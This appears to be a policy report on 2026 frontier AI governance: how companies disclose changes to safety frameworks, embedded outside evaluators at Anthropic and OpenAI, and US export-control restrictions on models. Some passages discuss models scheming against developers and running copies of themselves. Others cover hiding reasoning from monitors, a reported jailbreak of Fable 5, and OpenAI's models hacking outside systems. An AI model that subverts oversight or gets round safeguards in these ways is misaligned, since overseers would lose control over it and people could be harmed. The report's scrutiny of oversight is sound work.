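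Across all eight, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. So for about a third of the material changes, the company named the general area but didn't say what had changed. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions when it removed the number from its threshold. OpenAI dropped a commitment to keep enabling external research and government access, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this.

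The overall rates exclude the best and worst cases. Anthropic published redlines for five of its revisions, and the rate for each would be zero. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so they have no rate. If xAI's 88 material changes were counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to about 71%.

### Whether companies hide bad news

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. This figure overstates how far the frameworks have declined, partly because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as improvements, the share falls to about 48%. Zhu also coded a change as a weakening if it made a commitment weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Without these mixed cases, the original 75% falls to 70%.

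Under the strict reading, which counts vaguely described changes as undisclosed, companies failed to disclose 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions, although the difference was tiny in some. Under the lenient reading, which counts only changes left out altogether, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about equally likely to omit either kind of change, but more likely to describe a change vaguely if it weakened a promise.

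Zhu does not conclude that anyone meant to mislead. People who write changelogs may be more inclined to describe what they added. The rate also weights every change equally, though some matter far more than others. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind, and explained the decision at length. Meta openly replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its rule for high-risk models. Both changes count as announced, but they reduced control over dangerous models more than many unannounced edits did.

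### Language models as coders

Deciding whether a company has announced a change takes judgement. In this study, a Claude model first coded all 710 commitments using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and accepted the rest after a spot check. Three further runs of the model contradicted at least one code on 249 commitments, so Zhu examined those again and had new copies of the model code them without seeing the earlier answers.

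The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after the second examination, mostly because Zhu moved many changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict rate counts both categories, so it fell only from 67% to 64%. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings became smaller but remained.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

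Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and also wrote the rules and settled the disputes. All the models came from Anthropic, whose two revisions in the table supply 165 of the 392 material changes. There is no sign that this biased the results, but coding by independent people, or by another company's models, would make them more convincing. Zhu has published the documents, rules and codes, so others can repeat the coding. Until they do, the strict rate is a reasonable estimate, but the lenient rate is much less certain.

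### A duty to list every change

California requires a large developer to justify a material change to its framework, and the EU's code of practice calls for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can satisfy either with a general statement about a group of commitments. In the revisions Zhu traced, the strict rate was 60% before California's law took effect and 67% after. Three revisions before and five after are too few to show that the law made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped.

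Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment, and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. Longer explanations would not be enough, since Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and the strict rate was still 67%. A redline would meet this requirement, but a company could bury an important change among dozens of trivial edits, and readers would still have to work out what each edit meant.

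The proposal is sensible because it would cost little and reveal no trade secrets. Its main weakness is that the developer would decide which changes are material. A regulator could check the developer's judgment by comparing the two versions. The EU's AI Office is well placed to do so, since companies that sign the code must send the office each update within five business days.

The duty would also work better if developers had to keep old versions online. Anthropic publishes a detailed changelog for a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, but has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against them. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with an edited file that had the same version number. The edit removed models that only match the current frontier from the framework's scope, leaving those that exceed it.

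Listing changes would not stop a company from weakening its promises. Anthropic, for example, removed its pause commitment publicly. But officials, investors and customers would know which promises had been weakened and could respond while the change was recent.

### Whether companies keep their promises

Outsiders can check whether a developer has kept a promise to publish something. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Google published its model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, and British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

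Most of the important promises concern what happens inside the company, such as testing a model before staff use it or restricting who can copy its weights. A company could break these promises without its published documents showing it. It could also have excellent safeguards and describe them badly. Both the index and the framework grades reward good documentation, so a company can raise its score by writing more without becoming safer. Checking whether a company keeps its promises requires seeing its test records and security logs and talking to its staff, which usually requires the company's permission.

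## Case reports of outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each began letting evaluators from independent organisations question staff and see some of the unreleased models and internal records behind the companies' published promises. The companies set different terms, which affect how much of what the evaluators learn can reach anyone else.

### What tests of a finished model miss

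Until recently, developers often gave outside testers only the final checkpoint, the version of the model they were about to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. (Apollo tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, which it calls scheming.)

The first reason for evaluators to work inside AI companies is that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model in-house, long before release. A model with unintended goals might run copies of itself without permission or sabotage the training of its successor. The second is that safety depends on the company as well as the model. Someone who receives only the model cannot see whether the company monitors all staff use of it, or how staff respond to a warning. The third is that models may recognise a test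 and behave differently.

Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument is convincing, but embedded evaluators might have missed the problem too, since OpenAI's own engineers did not grasp the early signs. Apollo also stood to benefit from the argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator.

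### The September pledges

The idea gained support quickly after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (passage quoted in full in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei considered this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. Companies that make such promises need a way to verify them, as rival governments do with a treaty.

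Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for other AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September, and the leaders of xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators that month.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of text followed by a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

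1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
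4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord says turning these measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties itself. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

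A company that ignored the Accord would therefore face criticism but no penalty under it. A large developer could make its promise enforceable under California's SB 53 by writing that promise into its safety framework. Without such a step, outside audits will remain voluntary unless lawmakers require them, as the draft Great American AI Act would.

The third layer also requires less access than Amodei proposed, because an outside auditor could assess a company's controls on occasional visits, without an employee's continuing access.

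### Terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Before 2026, outside testers often worked under much tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts at the time. These required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated both the output of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. An assessor could therefore need OpenAI's permission to disclose the restrictions it worked under. OpenAI still had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

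Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares Anthropic's terms for METR with OpenAI's terms for Apollo, the most detailed of its four agreements to become public.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Amodei pledged "ongoing" access | Four months |
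| Access | Internal tools and systems, company equipment and a place to work | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Scope | Assessments of risk, which METR publishes | Four claims about whether models covertly work against OpenAI |
| Redaction | In METR's first assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
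| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether Anthropic used its right, and whether findings depended significantly on what it removed | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with restrictions on using what employees say |

春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) reports that METR's access at Anthropic is close to that of the company's own risk-assessment team, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) compares it to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

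OpenAI starts from a question and grants an evaluator the access it thinks is needed to answer it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and considers the four partners credible, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible, and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. He reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

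Security is a reasonable argument for limiting access, because evaluators who know a developer's secrets are attractive targets for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A company can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on the company's equipment, as Anthropic does.

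With OpenAI's approach, evaluators may never learn that they should have asked a different question. METR's agreement with OpenAI reduces this problem for one project, the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in that run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, read records of what the model did, and set its own priorities within the agreed access and safety rules, but it is not free to follow a lead into another training run.

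Goodfire's role is further from independent oversight. Its researchers will study the internal activity of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's staff monitor and debug training, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for more than $5 billion, which would be some evidence that Goodfire values its independence.

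### Conversations and delays

Two of OpenAI's terms could matter as much as the limits on access. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and careless remarks. But some information exists mainly in people's memories, such as whether a manager dismissed a warning. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If an employee told Apollo something similar and no document confirmed it, OpenAI could keep the details out of Apollo's report.

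OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). A delay could give the company time to fix a security flaw before attackers read about it, but a long one could keep a warning from the public until after the model's release.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to disclose such restrictions as essential and calls it "meta-transparency". This right is a clear improvement on the 2025 contracts. Even if readers don't learn what OpenAI withheld, they can learn that it withheld something and how much that weakens a conclusion.

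### What METR could publish

The first major result came on 5 November, three weeks after METR's access began. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

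Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is credible here, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research could help competitors speed up theirs. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them.

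Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment on the points they would most benefit from checking. Anthropic had announced in October that it could require only narrow redactions, but its rights over this assessment covered all non-public information. If a company can remove most of the best evidence, it does not need a veto. Still, METR's right to disclose the redactions worked as intended, because readers know how much is missing.

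METR had been able to publish more openly earlier in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning. Apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

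The heavier redactions in November may reflect the more sensitive subject, the greater access, or both. If evaluators see more secrets as they gain access, they may well be able to publish a smaller share of their evidence.

Results from the OpenAI agreements will take longer. Apollo will publish one report on whether training encourages models to subvert their developers and another on evaluations, internal use and detection. If its four months began when it announced the pilot, they will end in mid-March 2027.

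In September, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asked how to ensure that embedded evaluation produces useful results. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR's assessment supports their concern, since nobody without the same access can repeat it. Anthropic could address this without publishing its secrets by letting a second independent organisation examine the same evidence and publish whether it agrees.

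### Minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations tried to set standards before either arrangement began. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, set out five:

- Evaluators are independent. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on what they find.
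- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies do not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators have funding they can count on even then.
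- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, except where customers' data needs protection.

The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff. Transluce and METR benefit from wider access, but that does not make the conditions unreasonable, and most resemble what people already expect of financial auditors.

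METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the letter's condition on access, since both use much the same benchmark, the access that the company's own risk assessors have. OpenAI meets the second condition better than the fifth, because it chose four organisations but limited what each can see. Both companies let evaluators disclose the restrictions they work under. However, Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information is broader than the letter allows, even if Anthropic had good reasons for the redactions it made.

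Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a way to organise the work. A developer makes specific claims about safety, and the evaluators try to verify or disprove each one and publish the result. This makes it easier to see what an evaluation covered, and prevents a company from treating a general visit as approval of everything it does. OpenAI's pilot uses this design, with four claims:

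1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong evaluations do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, someone could detect that reasoning.

A single clear attempt would disprove the third claim, but finding no attempts would not prove it. If Apollo's work on the fourth claim shows that a model could hide its reasoning, finding no attempts in internal use will be much less reassuring. Six people working for four months is two person-years of work, which is not much for testing four such broad claims about one of the world's largest AI developers.

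Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Neither the right to publish nor employee-level access ensures that findings influence decisions. The Accord's fourth layer could help, because a board committee that received evaluators' reports would find it harder to claim that it had not known about a problem.

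### Independence and payment

Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts that METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accounting firm would have to treat ties like these as conflicts of interest, and suggests that METR hire one to review the ties publicly. This is a good suggestion, because the review would cost little compared with the evaluations, and readers who cannot see the redacted evidence have more reason than usual to ask who is interpreting it.

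METR's funding is another concern. METR takes no cash from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the funders expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof. METR has since become less dependent on any single grant of that size. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

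Anthropic's criteria say that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. But its arrangement with Accenture raises a more obvious conflict of interest than anything Gyges found at METR. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. That business relationship appears to break the first of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions.

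Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects that it and Accenture will each invest at least $1 billion over five years. Their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, more than five times METR's $71 million in new commitments. Unless someone creates a pooled fund, the evaluators with the most money may be those with the closest business ties to the developers.

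Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI offered all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, though some declined. Payment did not depend on the results. This removes the most direct incentive to please the company, but an assessor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid offending it.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, because government supervisors sometimes work inside banks alongside employees. Anthropic later likened METR's team to resident bank examiners. Gyges considers the comparison seriously misleading. Banks are legally required to accept government examiners, whereas Anthropic could ask METR's team to leave if the relationship broke down.

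The evaluators resemble bank supervisors in where they sit and what they can see, but not in their authority. A bank supervisor can demand records and has a legal route to penalties, whereas METR can only ask for records and publish what Anthropic does not redact. This may still help others exercise control.

METR has the right to publish its findings, whereas US bank examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. This partly compensates for METR's lack of legal power, because investors, customers and legislators can respond to what it finds, though heavy redaction weakens the advantage. Legal power does not guarantee action, as the Swiss regulator's handling of Credit Suisse showed.

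Gyges accuses METR of failing to fill a role that METR once disclaimed. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. In response to the broader worry, Anthropic says that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify and do not reduce it, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. This description of what METR can offer is fair, and more modest than the comparison with bank examiners.

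Gyges also objects that METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands. This would be decisive if METR had to watch everything the company does, but it matters less for a specific question, such as how much AI speeds up research, where a few experts with good access can learn a great deal. Gyges wrote this in mid-September. The terms Anthropic announced for METR a month later still gave it only six people inside the company and no legal right to stay.

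### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators also depend on employees speaking frankly, which carries considerable risks for them. OpenAI dismissed three researchers over accusations that they had shared confidential information with METR. A company that shares some secrets with an evaluator can reasonably expect staff to respect the agreed limits. But employees who are unsure what those limits are may say nothing, even about a danger the evaluator was brought in to find.

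The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for candid conversations with staff, but its protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a danger to certain people, but outside evaluators are not among them. Companies could reduce employees' uncertainty by telling them in writing what they may discuss with embedded evaluators and promising not to punish honest answers within those limits. Legislators could also add approved evaluators to the people whom employees can safely warn.

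## The United States' restrictions on frontier models in 2026

An embedded evaluator can warn people about a dangerous model but cannot withdraw it. In June 2026 the US government had two of the world's most capable models withdrawn in under seven hours, although Congress had never passed a law for that purpose. Officials used export controls against Anthropic and made an informal request to OpenAI. The two cases show what a government can do when it has power over developers but no settled procedure for using it.

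### From Mythos to the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds complicated flaws in software and works out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of such flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It could help banks and hospitals repair their systems but also help criminals break into them, so Anthropic initially gave access to only a handful of organisations.

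President Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May but cancelled the event. PBS reported that he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. That draft would have given officials access to a model for up to 90 days before its release to other partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that some people in the industry had pushed for 14 days. On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

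The order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has three main provisions on frontier models:

- Security agencies must create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models".
- Officials must design a voluntary framework. Developers can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners.
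- Nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30-day limit applies to the period before a model's release to trusted partners, not to the public. The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long partners can have exclusive access to a model. A developer and the government could therefore agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

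### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two successors to the preview on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone by midnight.

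*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' accounts of the reason for the restrictions. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could turn Fable into a cyber weapon. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

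Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic (2026) later listed eight other models that could reproduce the demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

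Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so anyone who has the demonstration can check it. If the result is right, attackers lost little when Fable became unavailable, but that does not prove Fable was safe, because a different jailbreak might have unlocked more. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a method that defeats its safeguards broadly.

Other explanations circulated. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. If that was the aim, fixing one jailbreak would not have been enough. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission.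 Commerce gave no specific reasons in the letter, so outsiders cannot tell which concern was decisive.

The two sides settled the matter by negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company also made four commitments to the government. GovCon Wire reports that these include earlier access for official testers and fast warnings about significant jailbreaks. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for selected American organisations that the government had approved.

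Officials had therefore used a compulsory order to get the kind of early access that the president had called voluntary ten days before the letter.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before GPT-5.6 came out, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance.

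OpenAI complied on 26 June by releasing a preview to about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

Based on its own tests, OpenAI had not placed GPT-5.6 Sol in its most dangerous category for hacking. The model found bugs in the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way of using a model. The administration cleared the model for broad release by 8 July, less than two weeks after the preview began.

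A request made before release does much less damage than a sudden withdrawal, because nobody relies on the model yet. But OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Anthropic lost its best products, so its agreement is weak evidence that the system was voluntary. A company that agrees to a request also has no order to challenge in court.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes in detail. With such a letter, the department's export-control bureau, BIS, can tell a company confidentially and immediately that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export, without first publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. BIS had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

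The regulation Commerce cited did not fit the order well. It covers military-intelligence use by people from specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Commerce applied it to every foreign national without identifying a military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Either way, Commerce still had to show that using the model counted as an export. Its reasoning probably ran as follows:

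1. Export rules cover technology and source code as well as physical goods.
2. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export.
3. Letting a foreign national use Fable releases the model's technology.

The third step is doubtful. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, but never see the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic direct access to the weights would probably be a release, so the department had a better case for restricting some of the company's staff than for restricting its customers.

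According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce will probably reply that distillation makes access equivalent to a release, because a rival could train its own model on Fable's answers. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign developers such as DeepSeek do this.

That argument is serious, because distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities. But export rules already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the definition of a deemed export excludes object code. The argument also doesn't match Sacks's stated concern, which was that people would use Fable for hacking, not that they would copy it.

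The essay and Rozenshtein consider several other legal routes, each with its own problem.

| Route | How it might work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Control individual answers | An answer that helps someone build controlled hacking tools could itself count as technology | Commerce restricted whole models, not particular answers |
| Control the weights | Developers would need a licence to transfer them | The weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers, so users never receive them |
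| Treasury sanctions | Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services | The law behind them protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |
| Emergency powers over communications technology | An existing order addresses foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American technology | The order was designed for imports |

Some lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model with civilian and military uses is the kind of technology they are meant to control. This explains why officials would want the power, but not why an answer from a hosted model counts as an export.

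Congress could settle the question. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that lawmakers doubted whether existing law covered such use. He still considers the legal basis for the Fable order plausible, so a court might have upheld it.

### The Legion lawsuit

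Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, lost access even though the order was aimed only at foreigners. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to cancel the order, and indicated that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the government had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the export regulations.

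Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal. The case therefore produced no ruling on whether access to a model is an export, and BIS could still send another developer the same kind of letter.

### The unpublished framework

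Officials finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had read it, or when companies would start using it. Selected technology companies received a preview. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out, and that more than 25 groups from the left and the right had asked the White House to publish the text.

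It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic facts that outsiders did not know, such as which models it covers and whether developers may share those models with foreign governments. Such sharing matters for safety as well as diplomacy, because the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

Without published rules or results, outsiders cannot tell whether or how officials have used the framework since August. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* describes the voluntary system as having already shaped the release of two powerful models. But the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 came before the framework was finished, so they show how officials acted without it.

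Some secrecy is reasonable. If developers knew the questions in the hacking benchmark, they could train models to do badly on them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. But officials could publish the procedure without publishing the test. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks what happens if 30 days pass before the testers have finished, or if the testers and the developer disagree about a fix. Officials could answer both questions without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

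### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the United States now has such a system in practice, because officials set the standard, decide who gets early access, and choose when the public can use the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June.

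The Center for American Progress calls the Fable order a stark contradiction of the disclaimer that Trump had signed. That is fair as a matter of policy, but the disclaimer legally limits only what its own section of the executive order authorises, and Commerce relied on separate export-control powers.

The GPT-5.6 case is stronger evidence of licensing than the Fable case, because OpenAI held back a finished model until officials agreed, while Anthropic released Fable without the government's approval and lost the model afterwards. But two cases in one month do not establish a permanent system, and because the framework is secret, it is hard to know whether the practice has continued.

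### Defenders and critics

Some commentators want the government to review models before release and think the June order was a good start. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is a sensible place to begin because testers can judge fairly objectively whether a model exploits a flaw. On this view, the order's main fault is that review is voluntary, so a reckless developer can refuse.

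This is a good argument for starting with hacking, but the Fable dispute shows that measurement is not enough. Both sides accepted that someone had got around a safeguard, but they disagreed about how much harm this made possible. A benchmark would settle that disagreement only if officials had set a threshold in advance.

Many critics of the Fable order also believe the government should be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic supports this if the process is transparent, fair, and based on technical facts. Transformer accepts that licensing may be necessary but calls this version arbitrary. It objects that officials had no formal tests or agreed threshold and acted only after customers were using the model.

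Critics also suspect a political motive. In February the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then celebrated the Fable order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

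The restrictions on OpenAI weaken this theory somewhat, since they show that officials were also worried about a company on better terms with the White House. But they do not disprove it, because OpenAI received a request and a quick clearance, while Anthropic received an order. Outsiders cannot tell whether the difference was due to the companies' cooperation, the models, or politics.

The danger would remain even if the motives in June were proper. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. The public text of the order would not prevent this. Large developers may also benefit from private bargaining, because they have access to officials that smaller competitors lack.

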